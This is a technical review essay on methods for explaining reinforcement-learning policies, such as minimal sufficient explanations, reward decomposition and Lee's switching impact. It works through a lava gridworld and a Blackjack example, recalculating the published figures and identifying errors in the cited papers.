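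The nine changes of mind are also hard to interpret because Khan and colleagues report no comparison group that reconsidered a recommendation without an explanation. They also report no test of whether students would reject a bad recommendation that came with a plausible explanation.

In 69 per cent of the responses, students wanted more information than the explanation gave. Many wanted the system to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses, none of which the model contained. The advisors raised the same problem, though they also thought the transition probabilities could help them check their impressions of which courses were hard.

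### A proof can leave out the reason

Students repeatedly asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. A minimal sufficient explanation doesn't have to answer this, because it proves that the recommended action has a higher value without showing where the alternative does worse.

In an example from the talk by Poupart and colleagues, completing six courses and covering three areas are each worth 100. The best action achieves these with frequencies of 0.67 and 0.95, so its value is 162. The second-best action achieves them with frequencies of 0.25 and 0.68, so its value is 93. The area requirement alone guarantees the best action 95, which is more than 93, so the explanation consists of that one term. But this omits the larger part of the difference between the actions, since the courses account for 42 and the area requirement for only 27.

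The grid shows a more serious failure. In cell (2,1), beside the lava, the cautious policy π0 moves left into the wall, and the alternative is to move up once. The table gives the discounted arrivals from that cell, calculated for this report.

| Action in (2,1) | Arrivals at goal | Arrivals at lava | Arrivals in ordinary cells | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9039 | 0 | 9.613 | 0.808 |
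| Up once | 0.8714 | 0.1000 | 2.864 | 0.743 |

The lava makes moving up worse, but the explanation leaves it out when the grid's three rewards are treated as values of a single reward variable. The lava's reward is the lowest, so its gain is zero. The explanation needs both of the other terms, since moving left leads to the goal about 0.90 times and to ordinary cells about 9.6 times.

Khan and colleagues say that their explanations implicitly cover dead ends, since a dead end has a low reward and the best action rarely leads there. That reasoning fails for the outcome with the lowest reward. The designer can get around this by making lava, the goal and the step penalty separate reward variables. Avoiding lava then has its own term, and the explanation is that moving left leads to lava-free cells about 10.5 times and to the goal about 0.90 times.

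To answer the students' question, Khan and colleagues extended the system so that it first explains the recommended action, then gives the same terms for the action the student prefers. In the grid with a single reward variable, this comparison makes the worse action, moving up, look better than moving left. Moving up reaches the goal almost as often, 0.87 times against 0.90, and spends far less time in ordinary cells. On these two terms alone, moving up scores 0.843 and moving left 0.808. The proof is still valid because the guarantee for moving left exceeds the full Q-value of moving up, but the comparison omits the lava, which is what makes moving up worse.

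With separate reward variables, the comparison includes lava. It shows 10.5 arrivals in lava-free cells for moving left and 3.7 for moving up. But most of that gap comes from the time π0 spends pushing into the wall, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the danger of moving up.

*Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a 2011 workshop version of the work by Khan, Poupart and Black, points out that the program has already computed the other actions' frequencies and can give them to students who ask. In the grid, showing the complete rows solves the problem, because the user can see the 0.1 arrivals at the lava. This loses some of the brevity the method was meant to provide, but three numbers per action are manageable. The workshop version also says that the explanations can't justify the transition probabilities or the rewards. They prove only that the action is best if the model is correct.

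### An error about the Q-value

The original paper has a technical error in how it values the alternatives. Khan and colleagues define a policy that always takes action a in s₀ and follows the optimal policy everywhere else, and they equate its value with Q(s₀,a). But Q(s₀,a) is the value of taking a once and following the optimal policy afterwards, whereas their policy takes a again each time the agent returns to s₀.

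In course advising this makes no difference, because the state includes the term number and a student never returns to an earlier term. In the grid, an agent can return to a state. An agent that moves up every time it is in (2,1) has a value of 0.728 from there, compared with 0.743 if it moves up only once, because it faces the lava again each time it returns.

The error can't make a bad recommendation look justified. By the performance difference lemma, always taking a in s₀ changes the value by the advantage of a multiplied by the number of discounted visits to s₀. That number is at least 1, so always taking a is worse than the optimal policy exactly when taking it once is. But always taking a suboptimal action is at least as bad as taking it once, so the program may compare the guarantee with too low a value and stop before it has enough terms. The workshop version defines the Q-value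 correctly, and Khan's thesis omits the faulty policy.

### Explaining the difference instead of the total

A more direct solution is to choose terms from the difference between two actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, divides the reward into types that people recognise, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. The program learns a separate Q-value for each. Subtracting one action's Q-values from the other's gives a list of advantages and disadvantages.

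Their minimal sufficient explanation consists of the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined, and the smallest set of disadvantages that shows every advantage in the explanation is necessary.

Moving left rather than up in (2,1) gains 0.1000 by avoiding the lava and 0.0325 by reaching the goal more often, but loses 0.0675 by spending more time in ordinary cells. The gain from avoiding the lava is enough to outweigh the loss, so the explanation is that avoiding the lava is worth more than the lost time. Khan and colleagues' method missed this reason.

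Juozapaitis and colleagues also criticise the earlier method for assuming the lowest possible reward for everything it omits, which makes explanations longer. They instead use the values that the program predicts for the disadvantages. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, add that a pairwise explanation has to justify the choice over only one alternative. An explanation that covers all the alternatives at once may need a different reason for each.

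Erwig and colleagues tested pairwise explanations in a grid where an agent collects fruit and tries to avoid lightning. There were nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning, and in most comparisons a single type was enough. Khan and colleagues' method needed four terms for 117.4 million states when it used reward variables. Erwig and colleagues say this method effectively uses one reward component per state, which would limit it to small tasks, but that is true only of its basic form.

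A drawback of the newer method is that it shows users differences in predicted reward. Khan and colleagues deliberately reported visits because they thought numerical values were harder to grasp. Reaching the lava 0.1 times is easier to picture than a penalty of 0.1, unless the reward is in a familiar unit such as money.

The separate Q-values must also all describe the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an earlier learning method that trains the Q-values for each reward type as if that type were the only reward. In a small grid with treasure and gold, the agent stopped right below the treasure and kept pushing into a wall. Its gold Q-values were computed as if it would collect the gold later, and its treasure Q-values as if it would still get the treasure. No single policy matched both sets of values. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every type's Q-values using the action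 with the highest total Q-value. They prove that, in tasks small enough to store the Q-values in a table, each type's Q-values converge to the correct ones for the optimal policy.

In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, their method's explanations near the landing site unexpectedly consisted mostly of shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the landing pad. The crash penalty hardly mattered. Potential-based shaping would not produce this pattern, because it leaves advantages unchanged. A large difference in shaping reward therefore means that the shaping isn't potential-based or that the learned Q-values are inaccurate, and either problem would be worth fixing.

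### Persuading users

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith questioned whether users want a proof. In *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, they also worked on course advice but aimed for the most convincing explanation. They argue that people reason poorly with probabilities and give too much weight to the near future, so their program explains a recommended course by saying which courses it prepares the student to take next.

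To find these reasons, the program evaluates sequences of two actions followed by the optimal policy. For each possible next course, it compares the value of taking the recommended course first with the value of taking each alternative first. It then mentions the next courses for which the fewest alternatives would prepare the student better. In one example, it recommends a program design course because it prepares the student for software engineering and discrete mathematics.

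The program adds evidence from the grades of 955 past students, for instance that students with good grades in an introductory course tend to do well in the recommended one. It replaces most probabilities with words, such as "very likely" for anything above 0.8. These explanations are easier to read than a list of frequencies, but they don't prove that the action is optimal. The program also didn't use the past grades to calculate the best action. Dodson and colleagues claim that the method works in any domain without negative rewards, a condition that would exclude the grid.

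They had only planned a user study at that point. *An English-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes* (Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, 2013) presents a later version that generates conversational explanations in real time. According to Khan, Dodson and colleagues also ran a study in which users accepted these explanations more readily than minimal sufficient ones.

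Khan replies that his explanations are meant to help experts check whether the model is correct. He notes that a designer who only wanted acceptance could exploit people's biases, for example by comparing the recommendation with extreme alternatives or by rescaling the rewards so that bad outcomes appear mildly positive. A user might well accept such an explanation without learning whether the recommendation is good.

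## At which state does switching policies cost the most?

Khan and colleagues shorten an explanation by keeping only the terms that a proof needs. Lee shortens it further, to the single state where switching from the base policy to the contrasting one would lose the agent the most value. In the grid, he identifies this state as (1,0), the cell to the right of the start, where switching loses 0.029.

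That loss is slightly larger than the whole value difference between the two policies, 0.0284. The value lost by switching at one state is not a share of that difference, so the closeness of the two numbers does not mean that (1,0) accounts for all of it.

### Following one policy and then the other

The switching impact of a state s* is the value of one plan minus the value of another. Under both plans, the agent follows π0 until it first visits s*. It then continues with π0 under the first plan and switches to π1 for the rest of the run under the second. Lee measures both values from the start state, so a state that π0 rarely visits usually has a small impact, and a state that it never visits has none.

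Suppose s* is (1,0). Without discounting, an agent following the cautious policy π0 reaches s* in about 16 per cent of runs, mostly by slipping to the right from the start state. If it continues with π0, it turns back towards the left column. If it switches to the shortest-path policy π1, it heads right along the bottom row and then up past the lava. In the other 84 per cent of runs, the agent never reaches s*, so the two plans are identical.

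The switch here is permanent, unlike in an advantage, which also compares two ways of continuing from a state but has the agent depart from its policy for only one step. The result therefore suits questions about handing over control, such as whether a backup controller could safely take over from the main one at a given point.

Lee presents the comparison as counterfactual reasoning and borrows Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's three levels of causal questions, which are, from lowest to highest, association, intervention and counterfactuals. But by his own description of these levels, switching impact belongs to intervention, which covers the difference in expected outcome between doing one thing and doing another. A counterfactual question would concern a particular run, such as whether an agent that slipped into (1,0) and later fell into the lava would have survived under the other policy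 with the same slips. Switching impact can't answer that because it is an average over all runs.

### Visits before and after the switch

To calculate the impact, Lee divides the occupancy frequencies into two parts. Let i be the step at which the agent first visits s*, with i infinite if it never does. The anterior occupancy L(s) covers the time before that visit, and the posterior occupancy M(s) covers the time after it:

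L(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ = s, t < i)

M(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ = s, t ≥ i)

Both count arrivals, and they sum to Lee's ordinary arrival count K(s). The anterior occupancy includes the first arrival at s*, because the agent had not yet been in s* when it made that move. It also includes every arrival in runs that never visit s*, so "before the visit" covers those runs too.

Each part has its own recurrence. For the anterior part it is

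L(s') = Σ P(s'|s,π0(s)) ([s is the start] + γ L(s)), summed over every s except s*.

Because the sum omits s*, the agent can flow into s* but nothing flows out. The posterior recurrence picks up the flow from there:

M(s') = P(s'|s*,π(s*)) ([s* is the start] + γ L(s*)) + γ Σₛ P(s'|s,π(s)) M(s)

Here π is the policy followed after the visit. Solving the recurrence with π = π0 and again with π = π1 gives two posterior maps to compare. The anterior map is the same for both plans.

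Lee publishes all three maps for s* = (1,0) but labels both posterior maps as showing a switch to π1. The first must instead show continuing with π0, since it has no arrivals at the lava and many in the left column. The table uses the correct labels.

| Cell | Before the first visit to (1,0) | Afterwards, if π0 continues | Afterwards, if π1 takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0 |
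| (1,0) | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| (2,0) | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.188 |
| (3,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| (0,1) | 1.242 | 0.221 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 0.504 | 0.090 | 0.182 |
| (0,2) | 1.092 | 0.195 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 1.078 | 0.192 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 1.003 | 0.179 | 0.160 |
| Lava | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Goal | 0.794 | 0.142 | 0.127 |

Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards, with a step reward of −0.01, gives the value of each part. The anterior part is worth 0.7416 under both plans. The posterior part is worth 0.1304 if the agent keeps following π0 and 0.1009 if it switches to π1, so switching lowers the value by 0.0295, or 0.029 before the rounding in the published maps.

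The maps also show why switching lowers the value by 0.029. Switching loses 0.015 at the goal and 0.020 in the lava, but gains 0.0055 by shortening the route. This breakdown by reward, which covers only what happens after the switch, is probably the most useful part of the method for a reader, because the total alone doesn't show that lava contributes to the loss.

### A shorter formula

There is a quicker way to get the same impact. As in the split by first disagreement, the two plans differ only from one visit onwards, here the first visit to s*, when continuing is worth V₀(s*) on average and switching is worth V₁(s*). These values don't depend on how the agent got to s*, so the time of arrival affects only the discount. Let D(s*) be the expected discount γⁱ at the first visit, counting zero for runs that never get there. Then

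impact(s*) = D(s*) [V₀(s*) − V₁(s*)]

If s* is the start state, D(s*) is 1. Otherwise it is γL(s*). The extra γ is needed because L weights an arrival at step i by γⁱ⁻¹ rather than γⁱ.

The published figures confirm this. The anterior occupancy of (1,0) is 0.155 and the two policies' values there differ by 0.191, so the impact is 0.99 × 0.155 × 0.191 ≈ 0.029.

The formula also makes the posterior maps easier to interpret, because each entry is D(s*) multiplied by the arrival count of a run that starts in s*. For (1,0), D is 0.153, so the 0.020 for the lava combines the chance of getting to (1,0) with the chance of ending in the lava from there. Without discounting, the shortest-path policy falls into the lava in 13.5 per cent of the runs that continue from (1,0).

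The bar charts in Lee's explanation appear to show the posterior frequencies, although he describes them as the probabilities of ending at the goal or in the lava. Their scales stop at about 0.15. A reader who took the 0.142 as a probability would think that the cautious policy reaches the goal in only 14 per cent of runs, when without discounting it always does.

### What the shorter formula saves

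For each state, Lee's algorithm computes the anterior occupancy and then the posterior occupancy under each policy. It multiplies each posterior map by the rewards, sums the products, subtracts one total from the other and keeps the state with the largest result. The nine ordinary cells of the grid therefore need 27 iterative calculations. Comparing the policies' values needs just two for the whole grid, though Lee calls his algorithm only marginally more complex.

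With the shorter formula, one computes V₀ and V₁ once and then needs only D for each candidate. The occupancy frequencies give D directly. Once an agent has reached s for the first time, it makes as many further discounted visits, on average, as an agent that starts there, so

D(s) = n₀(s) / (the occupancy frequency of s under π0 for a run that starts in s)

In the grid, state (1,0) has an occupancy frequency of 0.225 when a run begins at the usual start and 1.469 when it begins in (1,0). Dividing the first by the second gives 0.153 again. Inverting a single matrix gives both frequencies for every state.

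In a larger task, one can skip the exact calculation for most candidate states. The denominator of D(s) includes the initial visit, so it is at least 1 and D(s) can't exceed n₀(s). D(s) also can't exceed 1. Where π0 has the higher value, the impact is at most the smaller of these two limits times the value difference at s. In the grid, this upper limit is 0.047 for (2,1), 0.043 for (1,0), and below 0.01 for every other cell except the start. The start's impact is the whole difference, 0.0284, so only (2,1) and (1,0) need an exact calculation.

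The maps are still worth having, but only for the state that ends up in the explanation.

Anyone who implements the original method should work from the recurrences above, because the printed algorithms contain several errors:

- All three occupancy algorithms reset their estimates to zero at the beginning of every pass. Each pass then repeats the previous one, so the estimates never settle and the loop never ends.
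- The anterior algorithm leaves s* out of the states it updates, when it should leave s* out of the sum. L(s*) then stays at zero, and every state except the start appears to have no impact.
- The posterior algorithm omits the discount factor from γL(s*), which makes the posterior frequencies about 1 per cent too large when s* is not the start.
- The equation for switching policies omits the term for a run that starts in s*, which wrongly gives the start state an impact of zero.

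The published maps don't contain the first three errors. For example, the anterior occupancy of (1,0) is 0.155, not zero, and the posterior frequency of the goal is 0.142, whereas omitting the discount factor would have made it 0.143. Lee's program was therefore probably correct on these points, but his results do contain the fourth error.

### Three ways to choose the state

Lee compares switching impact with two simpler criteria. One chooses the state with the largest difference in Q-values, |Q₀(s,π0(s)) − Q₀(s,π1(s))|, which is the value lost by taking π1's action once and then returning to π0. The other chooses the state with the largest difference in values, |V₀(s) − V₁(s)|, which is the value lost by following π1 permanently from s. He objects that neither criterion accounts for how likely the agent is to reach the state.

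The table gives his published figures for the grid, with the impacts recalculated in the last column.

| Cell | Q-value difference | Value difference | Impact | Impact, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.0284 |
| (1,0) | 0.038 | 0.191 | 0.029 | 0.0293 |
| (2,0) | 0.045 | 0.146 | 0.008 | 0.0076 |
| (3,0) | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.008 | 0.0083 |
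| (0,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), each | 0 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0083 |

According to the dissertation's text, the first two criteria both pick (2,1), beside the lava, while switching impact picks (1,0). But the figures show the largest value difference, 0.191, at (1,0), and (2,1) is only fourth, at 0.081. So the value-difference criterion picks the same state as switching impact, and the experiment doesn't show that switching impact picks a better one.

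The corner cell (3,0) does illustrate Lee's objection, however. It has the second-largest value difference, 0.182, but its impact is zero because the cautious policy never goes there. With slightly different numbers, the value-difference criterion could have selected a cell that the base policy never visits.

Weighting the Q-value differences by π1's visits gives the split by decision with π0's advantages, in which (2,1) still ranks first. So there are two reasonable answers, even after accounting for how often the agent reaches each cell. The shortest-path policy's departures from π0 reduce value the most in (2,1) if π0 makes the later decisions, but switching permanently to the shortest-path policy reduces value the most in (1,0).

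Three more inconsistencies affect how to read the results. Lee's example sentences for the two simpler criteria are swapped. The one for Q-values describes a permanent change of policy, and the one for values describes a single changed action.

The map gives the start state an impact of zero, although switching there means following π1 from the beginning and loses the entire value difference. Correcting this doesn't change the answer in this grid, because (1,0) still ranks slightly higher, at 0.0293 compared with 0.0284 for the start. In other tasks the start state could well rank first, and the explanation would then only repeat that one policy is better than the other. An engineer might reasonably exclude the start for that reason, but should say so.

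The third inconsistency is the step reward, which the text gives as −0.04. With the frequencies in Lee's maps, that reward would make the impact of (1,0) about 0.013, while −0.01 gives about 0.030, close to the published 0.029. At −0.04 the cautious policy would also no longer be the better one, because the shortest-path policy's value at the start would be about 0.006 higher. So the published figures almost certainly come from a step reward of about −0.01. Recalculating them with that reward and a discount factor of 0.99 reproduces all the differences to within about 0.001.

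### Why the impacts don't add up

The published impacts sum to about 0.077, but the policies' values differ by only 0.029 in the same figures. Including the start state's missing impact raises the sum to about 0.106. An engineer can therefore use these numbers to rank states but not to divide the value difference among them.

The five cells with a recalculated impact of 0.0083 show why. In four of them, (0,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), both policies choose the same action. An agent that switches to π1 in any of these four behaves exactly as before until it slips down into (2,1), the first cell on its way where the policies differ. Switching in any of the four therefore loses exactly as much value as switching in (2,1), so the sum counts the same loss five times.

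This also means that a state can have a positive impact even if both policies choose the same action there. A user who reads that switching at (0,2) lowers the value by 0.0083 might look for a bad move in (0,2) and find none. A sensible fix would be to limit the candidates to states where the policies choose different actions. That removes the four duplicates, but the impacts still aren't additive, because a single run can pass through several of the remaining states.

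The split by first disagreement avoids this overlap by assigning each run to just one cell. For (1,0), it multiplies the value difference by 0.1099. Switching impact multiplies the same difference by 0.1533 because it also includes runs that passed through (2,1) before drifting down and back to (1,0).

Because of those extra runs, the impact of (1,0) can exceed the whole difference. Under the cautious policy, an agent that slips down from (2,1) starts the long way back along the bottom row. When it gets to (1,0), the shortest-path policy takes over and sends it back towards the lava. The agent has then spent steps on the cautious policy's detour without getting the safety it was meant to provide. This combined plan has a value of 0.8427 at the start, lower than the value of either policy followed throughout (0.8720 for π0 and 0.8436 for π1).

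Some of the value lost by switching can therefore come from a bad fit between the two policies, even if the second works reasonably well by itself. This matters if someone plans to change controllers during a run, but it is a poor reason to conclude that π1 has a defect at that state.

A related problem arises when π1 takes over in a state that it would never reach by itself, because a trained policy can behave badly there. Lee trained an agent on a 25-by-16 grid with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q-values from experience. The agent learned the best route from the start, but it failed to reach the goal from a cell outside that route, although the optimal policy succeeds from the same cell.

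If such a policy is the contrasting one, a large impact may only mean that it had little training at s*. An engineer can check this by looking at π1's own occupancy frequency at s*. In the small grid, that frequency is 0.153 at (1,0), so the shortest-path policy does reach that state on its own.

The result of Lee's algorithm also depends on which policy is the base and which is the contrast. The algorithm selects the state with the largest signed impact, whereas the two simpler criteria use absolute differences. If the shortest-path policy were the base and the cautious policy the contrast, switching would improve the value from every ordinary cell, so the impact at each of those cells would be negative. The algorithm would then select the goal or the lava, where the impact is zero because the run is already over. Finding the switch with the largest effect in either direction requires ranking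 the impacts by absolute value and reporting the sign separately.

### The Blackjack comparison

Lee's second experiment uses Blackjack, a card game in which the player tries to finish with a higher total than the dealer without going over 21 (going bust). A state consists of the player's total and the dealer's total. The base policy is the optimal one. Under the contrasting policy, the player follows the dealer's rule of drawing cards until the total is at least 17.

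Switching policies has the greatest impact in a state where the player has 16. The optimal policy stops there, while the dealer's rule draws another card. Lee's chart shows the outcomes as percentages, which sum to 99 for the dealer's rule because of rounding.

| Outcome for the player | Optimal policy | Dealer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with the higher total | 0 | 9 |
| Wins because the dealer goes bust | 42 | 16 |
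| Draws | 0 | 4 |
| Loses with the lower total | 58 | 8 |
| Loses by going bust | 0 | 62 |

This explains the choice better than the grid charts do, because the percentages describe what happens once the player is in the chosen state. A player who stops at 16 can win only if the dealer goes bust, and loses more often than not. The optimal policy still stops there, because a player who draws goes bust 62 per cent of the time, before the dealer has to take any risk.

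The dissertation gives the dealer's total in this state as 10 in one place and as 5 in two others. The outcomes in the chart show that 5 is correct. For a dealer with 10, 8 of the 13 ranks, including the ace, bring the total to between 17 and 21 on the next card. If all ranks are equally likely, that dealer goes bust in at most 38 per cent of hands, which is less than the 42 per cent in the chart.

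The reported impact of 0.029 is also doubtful. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the expected result from this state is −0.16 under the optimal policy and −0.45 under the dealer's rule, a difference of 0.29. The dealer's first card is a 5 in only one hand out of 13, so even if the player always had 16 then, the impact would be at most about 0.022. The true figure must be considerably smaller, because the player usually has some other total. The grid example reports the same 0.029, so Lee may have copied the sentence from there without replacing the number.

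None of these errors affects the switching method, since the corrected recurrences and the shorter formula agree. But the two experiments support the method less than the dissertation claims. The grid results do not distinguish impact from the value-difference criterion, and the Blackjack results do not show how large the impact is. Both tasks are also small enough for a program to list every state, which the method currently requires.

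No published follow-up appears to exist. Lee's project page, *XRL*, lists only the dissertation and an abstract he wrote with his supervisor, Michael Littman, for the 2022 meeting on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making (RLDM). According to RLDM's *Call for abstracts*, that meeting accepted work based on abstracts and published no proceedings.

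## How does the grouping of states change the explanation?

Switching impact picks out a single cell, which works in a grid of only nine cells. In a task with millions of states, the agent may reach any one state so rarely that the state's impact, or its share of the value difference, means little to a reader. People therefore report results for groups of states, such as all the positions beside a hazard or all the hands in which a card player goes bust.

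Grouping states differently can greatly affect what a reader concludes, even when every number is exact. The grid figures below are again original calculations. The cautious policy π0 still leads the shortest-path policy π1 by 0.0284.

### Groups of states with equal rewards

A group's occupancy frequency, written N(G) here, can exceed 1 even if the agent never returns to any state. Khan and colleagues point out that this can happen in course advising, where a student is never in the same state twice but can spend several terms in different states of the same group. Each of those terms counts as a visit to the group.

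In any exact split, a group's share of the value difference is the sum of its states' shares, so grouping never changes the total. If every state in the group has the same reward r, the group's share in the split by reward is r × (N₀(G) − N₁(G)). Calculating it takes only one reward and two frequencies, however many states the group contains. This is why Khan and colleagues need only one term per value of a reward variable, and why the earlier tables could combine the ordinary cells.

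When a task has several reward variables, each state belongs to one group per variable, so Khan and colleagues' groups overlap. This doesn't count any reward twice, because each variable contributes only its own part of the reward. But if an engineer lets groups overlap without dividing the reward, the shares will add up to the wrong total.

If all the states in a group have the same reward, the group's contribution to the difference in value will be correct, but the grouping can still obscure the reason for it. In Lee's Blackjack comparison, for example, groups for wins, draws and losses would account for the whole difference in value when the player has 16. But they wouldn't show that most losses under the dealer's rule come from going bust, which is the reason to stop at 16.

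### Groups of states with different rewards

If the rewards in a group differ, the number of visits is no longer enough. One also needs the group's average reward per visit, r̄(G), which is the total reward the policy earns in the group divided by N(G). The group's share of the value difference then has two parts:

N₀r̄₀ − N₁r̄₁ = (N₀ − N₁) r̄₁ + N₀ (r̄₀ − r̄₁)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, since the two N₀r̄₁ terms cancel. The visit part, (N₀ − N₁) r̄₁, is the effect of visiting the group more or less often. The within-group part, N₀ (r̄₀ − r̄₁), is the effect of earning a different average reward there.

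Suppose someone combines the goal and the lava into one group called "end of the run", because a run ends in either cell. The table counts arrivals.

| | π0 | π1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals at the goal | 0.936 | 0.922 |
| Arrivals at the lava | 0 | 0.026 |
| Arrivals at either | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Average reward per arrival | 1 | 0.945 |
| Total reward | 0.936 | 0.896 |

The cautious policy, π0, arrives in this group slightly less often but earns 0.040 more there, the sum of a visit part of −0.011 and a within-group part of +0.051. A reader who saw only the arrivals would think the policies finish their runs almost equally well, with π1 slightly ahead. The arrivals are close because π0's extra arrivals at the goal offset more than half of its reduction in arrivals at the lava. A reader can tell from the within-group part that something inside the group matters, but has to look at the separate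 cells to find out that it is the lava.

Gains and losses in reward can cancel within a group, just as differences in visits can. In a group of "safe cells" that contains the goal and all the ordinary cells, π0 gains 0.0142 at the goal and loses 0.0116 by taking longer to get there. The group's share is therefore only 0.0026, which makes the policies look almost the same outside the lava.

The two-part formula doesn't help much with this group. It gives a visit part of +0.166 and a within-group part of −0.164, each nearly six times the size of the whole value difference. The visit part is large because the formula counts π0's extra arrivals at the group's average reward of 0.141, although almost all of them are in ordinary cells and earn −0.01. The within-group part corrects for this. When the parts are much larger than the share they add up to, the group probably combines states that should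 be separate.

The parts also depend on which policy's averages one uses. One could equally well multiply the change in visits by r̄₀ and the change in average reward by N₁. This makes little difference for the end of the run, where the parts become −0.012 and +0.052, but for the safe cells they change from +0.166 and −0.164 to +0.140 and −0.137. Using the midpoint of the two policies' averages treats the policies symmetrically but doesn't make the group more meaningful.

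### Which states, or which moves?

A group's average reward can differ between policies because they spend their time in different members of the group or because they earn different rewards in the same members. Let p(s) = n(s)/N(G) be the proportion of a policy's visits to the group that fall in state s. Then

r̄₀ − r̄₁ = Σ [p₀(s) − p₁(s)] r₁(s) + Σ p₀(s) [r₀(s) − r₁(s)]

where r₀(s) and r₁(s) are the expected rewards for each policy's action in s. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition. They use it, for instance, to separate the effect of an older population on a country's death rate from the effect of higher death rates at each age. Economists use a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps.

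The grid needs both terms if one counts visits, because the lava's penalty then belongs to the cell from which the agent slips into it. Take the four cells where the policies act differently, (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (2,1). The cautious policy visits this group 0.877 times and the shortest-path policy 0.545 times. The group's share of the value difference is 0.022, which has three components:

| Component | Contribution |
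|---|---|
| π0 spends more time in the group | −0.019 |
| π0 spends a larger proportion of that time in (2,1) | −0.017 |
| π0's moves earn more in the same cells | +0.058 |

The cautious policy has the higher value here entirely because of its moves. It spends more of its time beside the lava than π1 does, which would lower its value if it moved as π1 does, but it moves into the wall, with no risk of falling in. The total of 0.022 does not separate these two effects, so the table is probably more useful to an engineer deciding whether to keep an agent out of a region or change how it acts there.

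### Why a group doesn't behave like a state

Running the occupancy recurrence on groups as if each were a single state usually fails, although it might reduce a task with millions of states to a few dozen equations. It fails because the chance of moving to another group depends on where in the current group the agent is. For example, an agent has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the goal on its next move from (2,2), but no chance from the start.

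To replace the nine ordinary cells with one state, an engineer has to average their transition probabilities. The table shows how much the result depends on the weights used in that average.

| Weights for the nine cells | Value of π0 | Value of π1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.814 | 0.481 | 0.333 |
| π0's occupancy frequencies for both policies | 0.872 | 0.769 | 0.103 |
| Each policy's own occupancy frequencies | 0.872 | 0.844 | 0.028 |

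With equal weights, the calculated difference is nearly 12 times too large, mostly because the calculation treats π1 as if it spent as much time in the dangerous corner (3,0) as anywhere else. Using π0's frequencies for both policies also exaggerates the danger, because π0 spends so much time in (2,1). Only each policy's own frequencies give the right values, which can be shown by adding up the recurrence over the states of each group. Weighting by these frequencies doesn't save any work, however, because the engineer must already know the frequencies of the individual cells.

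Even with the correct weights, grouping states preserves only discounted totals. In the combined state, π0 appears to have a 13 per cent chance of reaching the goal on its first move, although the goal is five moves away. An engineer therefore can't rely on the combined state to predict what the agent will do next.

The exception is a lumpable grouping of a Markov chain, in which all states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. The agent's exact position within a group then has no effect on which group comes next, so the groups form a smaller Markov chain and the recurrence works on them directly. Dean and Givan (1997) apply this idea to decision processes and require the probabilities to match for every action, a condition known as stochastic bisimulation. Their algorithm starts from any grouping and splits its groups into the fewest that satisfy the condition.

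The goal and the lava meet the condition on transitions because a run ends when it reaches either cell. Combining them keeps the calculation of visits correct but not the calculation of value, because their rewards differ. To preserve value as well, the grouping should start from groups of states with equal rewards.

When the agent follows a single policy, π0, the splitting starts with the goal, the lava and the ordinary cells as three groups.

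1. Only (2,2) can reach the goal in one move, so it needs its own group.
2. Among the remaining cells, (1,2) reaches (2,2) with probability 0.8 and (2,1) with probability 0.1. The others can't reach it in one move, so (1,2) and (2,1) each need their own group.
3. By the same reasoning, (0,2) separates because it leads to (1,2), and (2,0) because it leads to (2,1).
4. Next, (0,1) separates because it leads to (0,2), and (3,0) because it leads to (2,0).
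5. Only (0,0) and (1,0) are left together. They separate because (0,0) leads to (0,1) and (1,0) doesn't.

Each of the nine cells ends up in its own group, so the exact method does not reduce the number of states here. It helps more in tasks whose states include details that affect neither rewards nor transitions, such as the colour of a wall. Two policies can be compared on the same set of groups only if the condition holds under both.

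### Groups that are accurate enough for one policy

An approximate grouping may be acceptable if its errors are in states the policy rarely visits. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) make this precise by weighting errors in rewards and transitions by how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Their weights are occupancy frequencies multiplied by 1 − γ.

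One example is a long corridor with a reward at the left end. For an agent that always moves left, one group can contain every state except the rewarding one. This grouping makes the timing of the reward inaccurate, but the error is concentrated in the last step before the reward, a small part of the journey. If the agent always moves right, the group can also include the rewarding state, because the agent never reaches it.

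This is a problem for comparing policies, because a grouping that works for one can hide what matters about the other. In the corridor, a grouping made for the agent that moves right would remove the reward that explains why moving left is better. Mustakim and Lehnert's bound on the loss from planning with groups likewise requires small errors under two policies, the optimal one and the one produced by that planning.

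They also bound the error in a single policy's value by

(ε_r + ½ γ V_max ε_p) / (1 − γ)

where ε_r and ε_p limit the weighted errors in rewards and transition probabilities, and V_max is the highest possible value. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the errors by 100. Even with perfect transition probabilities, ε_r would have to be below about 0.00014 for the bound to guarantee that the grid's calculated values put the policies in the right order. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but a small value difference clearly leaves little room for them.

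Similar errors can affect policies learned from grouped states. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) defines the error of a grouping, ε, as the largest difference between the Q-values of two states in the same group for the same action. Approximate policy iteration, which uses estimated values, can produce a policy whose average loss per step grows in proportion to ε/(1 − γ). Russo proves that policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise its return, converge to a policy that loses at most ε per step.

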